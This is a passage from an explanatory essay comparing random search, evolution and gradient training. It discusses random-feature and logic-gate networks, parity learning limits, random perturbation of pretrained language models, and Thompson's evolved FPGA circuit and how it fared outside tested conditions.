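| Find the value that follows a given marker in a list | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
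| Add two 10-digit numbers, written in reverse order | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Decide whether a string of parentheses balances | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

For remainders, Zhong and Andreas tested the network on pairs it had not seen in training, so it could not have memorised the answers. Training the embedding was essential. When they trained only the output table, the network got 47.9% of the training pairs right but only 0.4% of the new ones, about the same as guessing.

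Training the embedding confined the network's activity to a small part of the range of values it could represent. In that part, the random layers already carried out a suitable calculation. For the remainder task, the learned embedding arranged the numbers in a circle, as fully trained networks do. A wide random network seems to contain many small procedures, and training the two tables is enough to find a useful one. The narrow networks contained fewer and mostly failed.

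Gradient training chose the codes for the inputs and outputs, so the perfect addition scores don't mean that a random circuit can add by itself. The tests also used numbers of the same length as those in training. Larger or less regular tasks were much harder for the random networks. When Zhong and Andreas tested whether networks of width 128 could memorise 262,144 arbitrary facts, the fully trained one learned about 80% and the random one less than 5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about ten million trainable weights predicted the next word roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

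### Learned gates on random wires

In 2022, Felix Petersen and his co-authors introduced networks in which every unit is a two-input logic gate. The wires between gates are random and stay fixed, and training determines which of the 16 possible functions each gate computes.

Gradient training requires quantities that can change in small steps, and a choice among 16 gates can't. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains how Petersen and his co-authors solved this. During training, signals can be any number between 0 and 1, and each gate function becomes a formula that accepts them. AND, for example, becomes a × b, which matches the ordinary gate when each input is 0 or 1. Each unit starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 formulas, and training adjusts the weights. At the end, each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight. To classify an image, the finished circuit counts the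 1s among the output gates assigned to each class and chooses the class with the most.

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares random wiring with its own wiring plan, in which each gate takes one input from a gate in the previous layer and the other directly from the original image. Training chooses this second input from 32 random candidates. The table shows average accuracies over five runs.

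| Images to classify | Gates per layer | Layers | Random wiring | Planned wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8,000 | 6 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8,000 | 100 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 128,000 | 4 | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 128,000 | 80 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 128,000 | 4 | 25.8% | 28.8% |
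| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 128,000 | 80 | 26.2% | 30.6% |

Even with random wires, the networks did far better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on the ten-class sets and 1% on the last. But adding more layers of randomly wired gates brought almost no benefit and sometimes made the results worse. An and colleagues traced this to the random wiring, which lets an early gate in a deep network affect nearly every output, so the training signals used to adjust it either fade out or conflict. In their own design, each chain of gates leads to a single output. In a trained network of this kind, they found that 88.4% of the gates passed on the value from the previous layer unchanged, and most of the others combined it with a piece of the image.

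Researchers disagree about how much random wiring hurts a network's performance. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), Petersen and his co-authors said in 2024 that fixed random connections don't reduce accuracy. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports that randomly wired networks typically need more layers or wider ones to match networks that learn their wiring. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes a compromise in which training selects each wire from a small random pool. Results from An and co-authors suggest that random wiring does little harm in shallow networks and more harm in deeper ones.

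Although the finished circuits contain nothing but exact logic gates, the best randomly wired one still misreads about 27 handwritten digits in every thousand.

### General rules and crude ones

Simplicity bias, which is present before training begins, helps a search for a reasoner avoid memorised lists. With the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured, the patternless functions that pass the tests are each so unlikely that their combined probability does not greatly exceed that of a short rule that also passes.

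But the bias also favours constants, rules that ignore some inputs, and rules that respond only to large changes. Tests quickly eliminate the constants, but a crude rule that happens to pass every test may be more likely to turn up than the intended rule, as in the four-input parity example.

Teney and colleagues produced a similar failure with images. They placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit, so both the colour and the digit predicted the right answer in training. Networks with the strongest preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate preference recognised the digits best, and those with a still weaker preference did worse.

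*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion when a very simple solution appears to solve a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades. Such a solution probably depends on a superficial feature of the data, even if it does well on test examples from the same source. Better tests can break the link between that feature and the right answer. Teney and colleagues, for example, tested their networks on images in which the colour was random and only the digit mattered.

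## What random search can find, and how training differs from it

A blind search through random circuits tends to find first the rules that those circuits compute most often. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg at IBM tested whether a search that learns from its failures would do better. On some tasks, his machine did no better than blind search.

### Friedberg's learning machine

*A Learning Machine: Part I* (Friedberg, 1958) described a program that tried to write other programs. Each candidate was a list of 64 very simple instructions that worked on 64 one-bit memory cells. For each place in the list, the learning program kept one instruction in use and one in reserve. It ran the candidate, checked an output bit, and gave credit to the instructions in use if the bit was right. If the bit was wrong, it might swap an instruction with a poor record for its reserve, and it occasionally inserted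 a new instruction at random. The tasks were tiny, such as copying a bit from one cell to another.

The machine learned some of them, but Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would. Friedberg, Dunham and North improved the design in a second paper in 1959, but by Minsky's account the new versions were still slightly worse than chance.

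The main trouble was deciding which instructions deserved credit. Suppose a program copies the input to cell 5 and then copies cell 5 to the output. Neither instruction helps without the other, so a learner that has found only the first scores no better than one that has found neither. But a program that ignores its input and always outputs 0 is right about half the time, so the learner keeps crediting its useless instructions.

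This explains why the machine did no better than chance. It did worse because most changes to a single instruction leave a program's output unchanged, so the machine spent many trials on near-copies of one failed program, while a random search would have moved on to something different. Minsky compared this to walking on a mesa, a flat-topped hill where small steps in any direction don't change your height.

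Friedberg and his colleagues pointed out that machines with the credit system generally did better than similar machines without it, and they took this as a sign that the system worked. Minsky thought their improvements had mostly made the search take bigger steps, which made it more like random search. His objection is hard to answer, because a method should at least beat guessing before anyone concludes that it learns. The second paper also found that dividing a problem into parts and dealing with them in order of difficulty helped.

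### Guess and check

Modern neural networks learn much harder tasks than Friedberg's, and the usual explanation is gradient training. Chiang, Ni and colleagues questioned this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients. One of their methods was plain random search, which they called guess and check. They drew all of a network's weights at random, kept the network if it labelled every training example correctly, and otherwise drew again. With very few training examples, the networks they kept did about as well on new examples as networks trained with gradients.

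Researchers call the proposed explanation the volume hypothesis. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the settings that fit the training examples fill regions of that space. According to the hypothesis, networks that also do well on new cases take up most of the volume of those regions. If so, gradient training succeeds mainly because such networks are common among those that fit, and the gradient's main advantage is speed. Results about random circuits would then also be a fair guide to what trained networks compute.

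Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Using 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7, they produced 2,000 networks by each method. With the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used, guess and check reached 82.8% accuracy on new images and gradient training reached 83.6%. With the starting weights engineers normally use, gradient training reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

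The size of the starting weights matters only to gradient training. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of these networks by ten makes the outputs ten times larger but doesn't change which label the network picks. But when the outputs are large, the measured error is close to zero as soon as every label is right, so almost no gradient is left and the weights stop changing. The boundary between the two labels then stays very close to some of the training images. With smaller starting weights, training continues and pushes the boundary further away.

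Peleg and Hein also took networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training images perfectly, and trained them further with gradients. This improved almost all of them on new images. The best networks therefore make up only a small part of those that fit the training images, and gradient training tends to move towards them. Widening the networks improved the results of gradient training but did little for guess and check. Adding layers generally worsened the results of guess and check, and either worsened those of gradient training or left them unchanged, so the effect of depth seems to come from the network's layout.

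All these experiments used tiny training sets, because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. A rule that assigned two labels by coin toss would fit 16 images once in 65,536 tries and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. A rule that chose randomly among ten labels would fit 600 images once in 10^600 tries.

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on larger training sets. It used a physics method for estimating volumes to estimate how much of the weight space belongs to networks with each level of training error and test performance. Typical networks with low training error generally did better on new cases than those reached by gradient training, particularly when the networks were narrow.

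### Counting networks without drawing them

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of training data. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, most of them far too large for guess and check. To make counting possible, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their basic network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks.

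They wanted to know how many of these networks have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy, a count that physicists would call a density of states. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates it as follows:

1. Start with some network and a running estimate of the count for each combination, with all the estimates equal.
2. Flip a few weights at random and measure the new network's two accuracies.
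3. If the estimated count for the new combination is no higher than for the old one, accept the change. If it is higher, accept with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and repeat, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

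The walk tends to land on common combinations because more networks have them. It can visit rare and common combinations equally often only if its estimates cancel out this difference, which means they have become proportional to the true counts. The largest count took nearly four weeks. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among networks that got every training image right. Guess and check would almost always find a network close to that accuracy, but it would take too long to run in practice.

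In the table, the first number in each pair is this estimate for random search, and the second is the average accuracy after gradient training on the whole training set at once. Fashion-MNIST is like MNIST, but with ten kinds of clothing instead of ten digits.

| Images | Training examples | Basic network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% / 58.7% | 29.5% / 55.2% | 30.9% / 59.5% |
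| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% / 83.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 68.7% / 84.1% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% / 88.5% | 72.9% / 85.5% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% / 58.8% | 32.4% / 53.6% | 33.4% / 61.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% / 76.5% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 62.0% / 77.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% / 76.4% | 65.6% / 71.0% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the basic network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient training fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's layout matters more as the amount of data grows. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, disagreed with Yang and colleagues.

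The results only partly support this explanation. The gap narrowed in every case between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it narrowed in five of the six cases, but it widened in three of the six when the researchers trained on small batches of examples, which is the more usual method. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. On MNIST, the basic network from random search made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell on the clothing pictures.

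Gradient training stayed ahead in all 18 comparisons, even where the gap narrowed. The networks were small, their weights could take only two values, and they labelled images that resembled the training images. None of these experiments tested reasoning. A roughly right rule labels most images correctly, but for some logical rules, being roughly right earns no credit.

### When a near miss earns nothing

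Suppose the target is the parity of three inputs, A, B and C, and a search has already found a candidate that computes the parity of A and B but does not yet use C.

| A, B, C | Target: parity of A, B and C | Parity of A and B | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
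| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rows that match the target | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A candidate that computes the parity of only A and B is right when C is 0 and wrong when C is 1. It scores 50%, the same as a candidate that uses one input or a machine that always outputs 0. If the target were A AND B AND C instead, "A alone" would match five of the eight rows, "A AND B" seven, and the full rule all eight. A search that keeps improvements could find that rule by adding one input at a time. With parity, the score doesn't rise until the candidate uses all three inputs.

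With any number of inputs, two different parities agree on exactly half of the possible combinations of input values. They disagree exactly when an odd number of the inputs that only one of them uses are true, which happens in half of the combinations. A candidate that uses 99 of the right 100 inputs is therefore correct only half the time, the same as random guessing.

Some rules that are not parities still score better than chance. A table that is wrong in one of the eight rows scores seven out of eight, so a search could correct the table row by row. But a table for 100 inputs has 2^100 rows, and correcting some of them gives no information about the others. The OR of all the inputs also scores better than chance, matching five of the eight rows here, but with 20 inputs its advantage over a coin flip is only about one in a million.

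### What evolution can learn

Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) proves that natural selection faces this kind of obstacle. Valiant treats an organism as a rule for responding to circumstances, and measures its performance by how well its responses agree with those of an ideal rule. In each generation, the organism has a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences shows roughly how well each performs. Selection picks a mutant that is noticeably better than the current organism if there is one, and otherwise one that is about as good. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal rule within a number of generations, mutants and experiences that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

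He proved that when every combination of inputs is equally likely, ANDs and ORs of unnegated inputs are evolvable but parities are not, whatever scheme of mutation the organism uses. His proof for parities does not depend on any unproved assumption about which computations are hard.

In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of rules is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner can efficiently learn it from correlational queries. In each query, the learner may submit any test rule and receives only an approximate figure for how well that rule's outputs correlate with the right answers. It never sees an individual case. Evolution in this model can therefore be quite powerful, but it can extract only limited information from its score.

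These queries reveal little about parity. If we write each true or false output as −1 or +1, a correlation of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement half the time. For any test rule, the squares of its correlations with all the possible parities add up to 1. If the learner can notice only correlations of at least 0.001, it can detect at most a million parities with one query. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 parities of 100 inputs. Even a trillion queries would cover less than one in a trillion of them, so for almost all targets the learner would find only that its test rules do no better than chance.

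### What gradient training can learn

Gradient training faces much the same limit. If N is a network's output, f is the right answer and w is one of the weights, the gradient of the average squared error is

2 × average of (N × ∂N/∂w) − 2 × average of (f × ∂N/∂w).

Here ∂N/∂w is the rate at which the output changes as w changes. Only the second term depends on the right answers, and it measures the correlation between those answers and another function of the input. For nearly all parities of many inputs, that correlation is too small to notice, so the network receives almost the same gradient whichever parity it should be learning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) made this argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* and showed training failing on parity in experiments.

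The limit applies when training averages over many examples, or when the gradient contains small errors. *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that training on one example at a time, with sufficient precision, can in principle learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parity. But the networks in the proof are specially built to carry out another algorithm as their weights change, so someone has to design the learner first.

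Ordinary networks first learn whatever is easiest to detect. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) altered photographs so that the range of values at each pixel matched that of a different class, though a person could still recognise the original object. Early in training, networks tended to assign these photographs to the class whose pixel values they matched. This tendency was strongest after about 500 training steps and faded as the networks came to rely on more complicated relationships between pixels.

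This order helps explain why gradient training works well on images, where averages and simple relationships already give a good start. Parity is the opposite extreme, with nothing simple to learn first, because any group of inputs that leaves out even one relevant input gives no information about the answer.

Most reasoning problems probably fall somewhere between the two. Someone who adds without carrying will still get some digits right, and a student who knows half the steps of a proof may recognise easy cases. Parity shows that a search that learns from its average score can be practically unable to find a rule that is short, exact and easy to carry out, but it doesn't show that training cannot produce a reasoner.

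### Equations and worked steps

A person who knows that the target is a parity can find it easily. Suppose the hidden rule uses some of the inputs A, B and C. Let a be 1 if the rule uses A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b and c the same way. Each example gives an equation for whether a sum of these numbers is odd or even. If the inputs 1, 1, 0 give the answer 1, then a + b is odd. If 0, 1, 1 gives 1, then b + c is odd. If 1, 1, 1 gives 0, then a + b + c is even. The first and third equations together show that c is 1. It then follows from the second that b is 0, and from the first that a is 1. The rule is the parity of A and C.

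This method, Gaussian elimination, works as well for 100 inputs. About 110 random examples are enough to determine the rule more than 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary computer solves the equations almost instantly. It succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly, whereas the evolutionary learner uses only averages. But it depends on clean data, because a few wrong answers among the examples can make the equations contradictory or lead to the wrong rule. No fast method is known for learning parities of many inputs from noisy examples.

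Gradient training can also learn parity if the network is trained on each intermediate result as well as the final answer. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved this for one type of network in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. Kim and Suzuki (2024) extended the result to a simple transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Their network computes the parity of pairs of relevant inputs, then combines the results in pairs until it reaches the final answer.

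With the extra scores, training can again find the rule one step at a time. One hundred inputs form only 4,950 pairs. The pair that produces a given intermediate result matches it every time, while every other pair matches it half the time, so the right pair is easy to identify. Kim and Suzuki proved that the network could learn the rule in a single gradient update if it received the correct earlier steps during training. They also proved that it could learn efficiently while generating its own steps, if extra data allowed it to check them.

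But whoever writes the intermediate answers must already know which inputs matter, and the answers reveal this, much as the intermediate goals did in Arthur and Polak's search. Language models get similar help from text in which people have written out their working, so their success doesn't show that scoring only their final answers would have been enough.

### Random changes to a trained language model

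Random search works much better when it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it for tasks such as solving problems. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced the second stage with guesswork:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the pretrained model, each with a small random change to all its weights.
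2. Score every copy on a small set of problems.
3. Keep the best copies, usually 50.
4. Give each new problem to all of those copies and take a majority vote.

The copies don't depend on each other's scores, so they can all run at once. On a cluster of 200 processors, the search brought a seven-billion-weight model to 70% in 3.2 minutes on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Across tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, the method mostly matched or beat standard ways of training by reward when the search used the same amount of computing as the training.

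Gan and Isola attribute this to how densely good models surround the pretrained one. They measured the share of random changes that raise a model's score by at least a given amount. In one family of models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, this share rose steadily with size. The helpful changes also became more specialised in larger models, and those that improved one task often harmed another. Gan and Isola say large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, and they compare good solutions near a small or untrained model to needles in a haystack.

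Their own tests limit what can be concluded about random search. When they applied the method to networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Their comparison with training by reward also favoured their method, because it set the majority vote of 50 models against a single answer from the trained model. When they gave the rival methods the same number of votes on Countdown, all of them reached about 79%.

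Some of the improvement also came from answer formatting rather than reasoning. Gan and Isola sorted one model's gains on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by cause. In 19.0% of the problems, the original model found the right number but wrote it in a format that the marking program rejected. In another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one was right.

### Are there really specialists nearby?

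Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then tested whether changing the weights was necessary. They left the weights unchanged and had each copy of the model add its own fixed random amounts to the scores for possible next tokens. One copy might always be slightly more likely to produce "so", and another "therefore". They then selected copies and combined their answers by vote, as Gan and Isola had.

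On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of copies. The table compares several tasks. Random changes to weights had an advantage in this comparison, because Dufour and colleagues drew 5,000 copies for them and 1,000 for the changes to output scores. The plain voting column gives the results when the unchanged model answers 50 times, choosing its words partly at random, without any selection.

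| Task | Original model | Random changes to weights | Random changes to output scores | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

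For a strong model, most of the gain comes from trying a problem in different ways and voting. In a larger comparison with equal numbers of copies, changing the weights and changing the output scores gave statistically indistinguishable results on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was significantly better on three of the other six. The gains are therefore hard to attribute to new methods of reasoning in the altered weights. However, Dufour and colleagues tested no language model with more than seven billion weights, and they don't rule out useful specialized models with weights close to the original's.

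Selection mattered more for weaker models, but on one task, sorting chemical reactions into classes, it mostly rewarded naming the most common class rather than telling the classes apart. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored at most 6.9% on this task with plain voting, and 24.9% with random changes to its weights followed by selection and voting. The selected copies named the most common class on 76% of the test questions. Always naming that class would have scored 31.9%.

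In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) looked for tasks on which random changes to a model's weights fail to help. They tried 300 random changes at several sizes, kept the 20 best and checked whether any of these still helped on new questions. On GSM8K, they found helpful changes in 12 of 18 models. They then tried nine more specific behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, returning the last word of the input or applying a letter cipher. For three of the nine, they found no helpful change in any model.

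Gradient training could produce these behaviours by learning one list of numbers for each layer and adding it to the network's internal activity, whatever the input. Gröger and colleagues tested how precise this adjustment had to be by rotating it away from the direction that training had found. At 50 degrees, it typically kept half its benefit. The three behaviours that random search never found had the narrowest range of adjustments that worked.

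Such a target is hard to hit by luck in a high-dimensional space. In a thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost always within a few degrees of a right angle to any chosen direction, so a randomly drawn adjustment would practically never come within 50 degrees of the target. Random changes to weights differ somewhat, because the network turns them into patterned changes in its activity, but they too found mainly the behaviours with wide targets.

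Gröger and colleagues think the model already has most of the abilities that these adjustments bring out. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, but their explanation also depends on what the pretrained model can already do. On either account, gradient training on an enormous amount of text did the harder job of producing those abilities before the random search began.

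### How far the analogy holds

Random assembly, evolution and gradient training all produce machines whose internal workings nobody planned. In all three, the parts used make some functions more likely to arise than others. Evolution and gradient training also select by a score, which can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same answers on every scored case.

Evolution and gradient training resemble each other more than either resembles blind search. Both make small changes and use partial success to choose the next change, which lets them find machines that fresh random draws would never find. Both become very slow when partial success isn't rewarded, as with large parities. Gan and Isola also point out that pretraining seems to leave a language model able to handle many new tasks with small adjustments, much as biologists have suggested that natural selection favours genomes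 from which an animal can learn quickly during its life.

Evolutionary search and gradient training differ most in how they assign credit. An evolutionary search has to try a change to find out whether it helps. To learn the separate effect of each weight in a network with a million weights, it would need about a million trials. Gradient training calculates all these effects together by working backwards from the error through each layer, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Friedberg's machine had no such method. Gradient training does, however, need parts that respond smoothly to small changes, which ordinary logic gates don't.

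Comparisons between a trained network and a lucky random circuit therefore fail in two ways. First, we can't infer the odds that training will produce a working language model from the negligible odds of drawing one at random, just as we can't infer the odds of evolving an eye from the odds of assembling one by chance. Second, in the image experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, trained networks did better on new cases than typical random networks that fitted the same examples. A calculation about the average circuit that passes a test therefore can't be applied to a trained network without evidence that training picks average circuits.

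Like random search, training gets no information from untested cases. A gradient is more informative than a pass or a fail because it indicates how to change every weight, but it is calculated from the same scored examples. If two procedures give the same results on those examples, and would still do so after any small change to the weights, their gradients are also identical. If training favours the procedure that also works on other cases, as it did with images, this is due to the network's layout, its starting weights and the way training moves through the possibilities.

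## Evolved electronic circuits outside the conditions that selected them

When a search evolves circuits on real chips, it scores them only on the inputs, temperatures, supply voltages and chips used in the search. Engineers have tested several evolved circuits outside those conditions.

### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in 1996 in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells take their functions and connections from bits in an on-chip memory. Each cell could compute any Boolean function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit.

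The input was a square wave that repeated either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second (1 kHz or 10 kHz). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells react within about five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

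Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score depended on how much the average voltage differed between the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the better circuits, each with an average of 2.7 random changes. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

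That makes about 250,000 tests, out of 2^1800 (about 7 × 10^541) possible configurations. Nobody knows how many of those configurations would work, so we can't judge from these numbers how lucky the search was. But no circuit in the first random population showed any ability. The highest scorer output a constant 5 volts whichever tone was playing, and its score was slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

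The search advanced through partly correct circuits. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 650, its output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still followed the 10 kHz wave. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Earlier runs had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise a circuit's score.

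Thompson also had to design the test with some care. He calibrated the score so that a circuit that simply connected input to output would get zero. Without this correction, small quirks in the measurement rewarded such circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

### Inside the finished circuit

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix the outputs of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1, one cell at a time, and keep each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. He checked the doubtful cases with an oscilloscope. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so they must have influenced the rest of the circuit in another way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

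The gates in Thompson's circuit were not performing logic. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally goes to one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 and 1. This reading is reliable only if the designer controls when signals can travel around feedback loops, usually with a clock. Thompson's circuit had many loops and no clock, and during the search its ancestors produced waveforms that he said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Whether a component computes a Boolean function can therefore depend on the circuit around it.

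Later probing explained much of the mechanism. The output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and within 200 nanoseconds of the fall it reflects how long the input had been high. Yet all detectable activity in the circuit dies out soon after the input rises, so something else must store the elapsed time. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's parts, as a possible cause. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

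Thompson tested the unconnected cells by holding their outputs constant. He did not cut their power, though popular accounts often say that the circuit stopped working when these cells lost power. Holding the outputs of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay. One cell at the bottom right was critical even though its own output was not connected to anything, but two active connections also ran through that cell.

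The 1996 paper reports moving the circuit to another part of the same chip. When researchers later loaded it onto a second chip of the same type, it performed worse but did not fail completely, contrary to the common claim that it worked on only one chip. Thompson's claim about the circuit's size was also more careful than many retellings. He thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need much more silicon, but conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

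### Other tones, temperatures and places

The chip's case was at 31.2 °C during the search, give or take 5 degrees. Thompson heated it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening.

| Test of the final circuit | Did the search cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two original tones, within the 10-degree range | Yes | No faults |
| Tones above 4.5 kHz, at 31.2 °C | Only 10 kHz | Steady 5 volts |
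| Tones below 1.6 kHz, at 31.2 °C | Only 1 kHz | Steady 0 volts |
| The 10 kHz tone at 43.0 °C | No | Brief drops to 0 volts |
| The 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C | No | Brief rises to 5 volts |
| Another 10 × 10 region of the same chip | No | Score about 7% lower |

The circuit worked well on tones it had never been scored on. In tests from about 0.6 to 31 kHz, it responded to fast waves as it did to the 10 kHz tone and to slow ones as it did to the 1 kHz tone, with a mixed response only in between. This is unsurprising, because a circuit that responds to the length of a pulse will give similar outputs for similar lengths.

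The circuit coped less well with unfamiliar temperatures. It made errors at two of them, the lower of which was less than 3 degrees outside the range the search had covered. The circuit's only measure of time was the natural behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature, so heating or cooling shifted the frequencies it could separate. The output was wrong only a small fraction of the time, but Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, notes that an operating range of 5 degrees either way is small by conventional standards.

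When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member was within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population again included a perfect circuit. He then moved this population back to the original region, where the new best circuit did worse and another member performed perfectly. A varied population was therefore easier to adapt than its best circuit alone, though someone still had to test the members to find which one worked in the new place.

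### Selecting under many conditions

Conventional design avoids much of this trouble by leaving most of what the silicon can do unused. Engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact and use components only in ways they understand. As long as each chip works within those restrictions, small differences between chips don't matter. Thompson wanted to leave evolution unrestricted and select for robustness instead.

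Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips of the same type from different batches. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltages would vary. A circuit would score well only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He did not promise success, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions, but he hoped a general solution would be easier for evolution to find than a specialised one.

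Thompson later built a controlled test environment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*). He set out a strategy for evolving robustness in *Explorations in design space* (1999) and continued the work with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

The strategy did not make unrestricted evolution on chips a standard engineering method. Whitley and colleagues say that evolving circuits in simulation has become more common because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. Research on unrestricted evolution on chips also almost stopped for two decades because the maker discontinued the type of chip Thompson used, and later chips generally had secret configuration-bit formats. This decline is therefore weak evidence about whether the strategy works.

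The remedy would have limits even if it worked as planned. A configuration that fails on one chip in ten still has a 35% chance of working on all ten test chips, if they are a random sample. The search also compares thousands of candidates on the same ten chips, so it may favour one that happens to suit them. A fair test therefore needs chips that were not used in the selection.

Whitley and colleagues showed that an evolved circuit can still depend on a particular chip and temperature, even on modern chips. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, on one chip and then loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the original frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. Normal behaviour returned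 when the chip cooled. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips, at frequencies within about 6% of one another.

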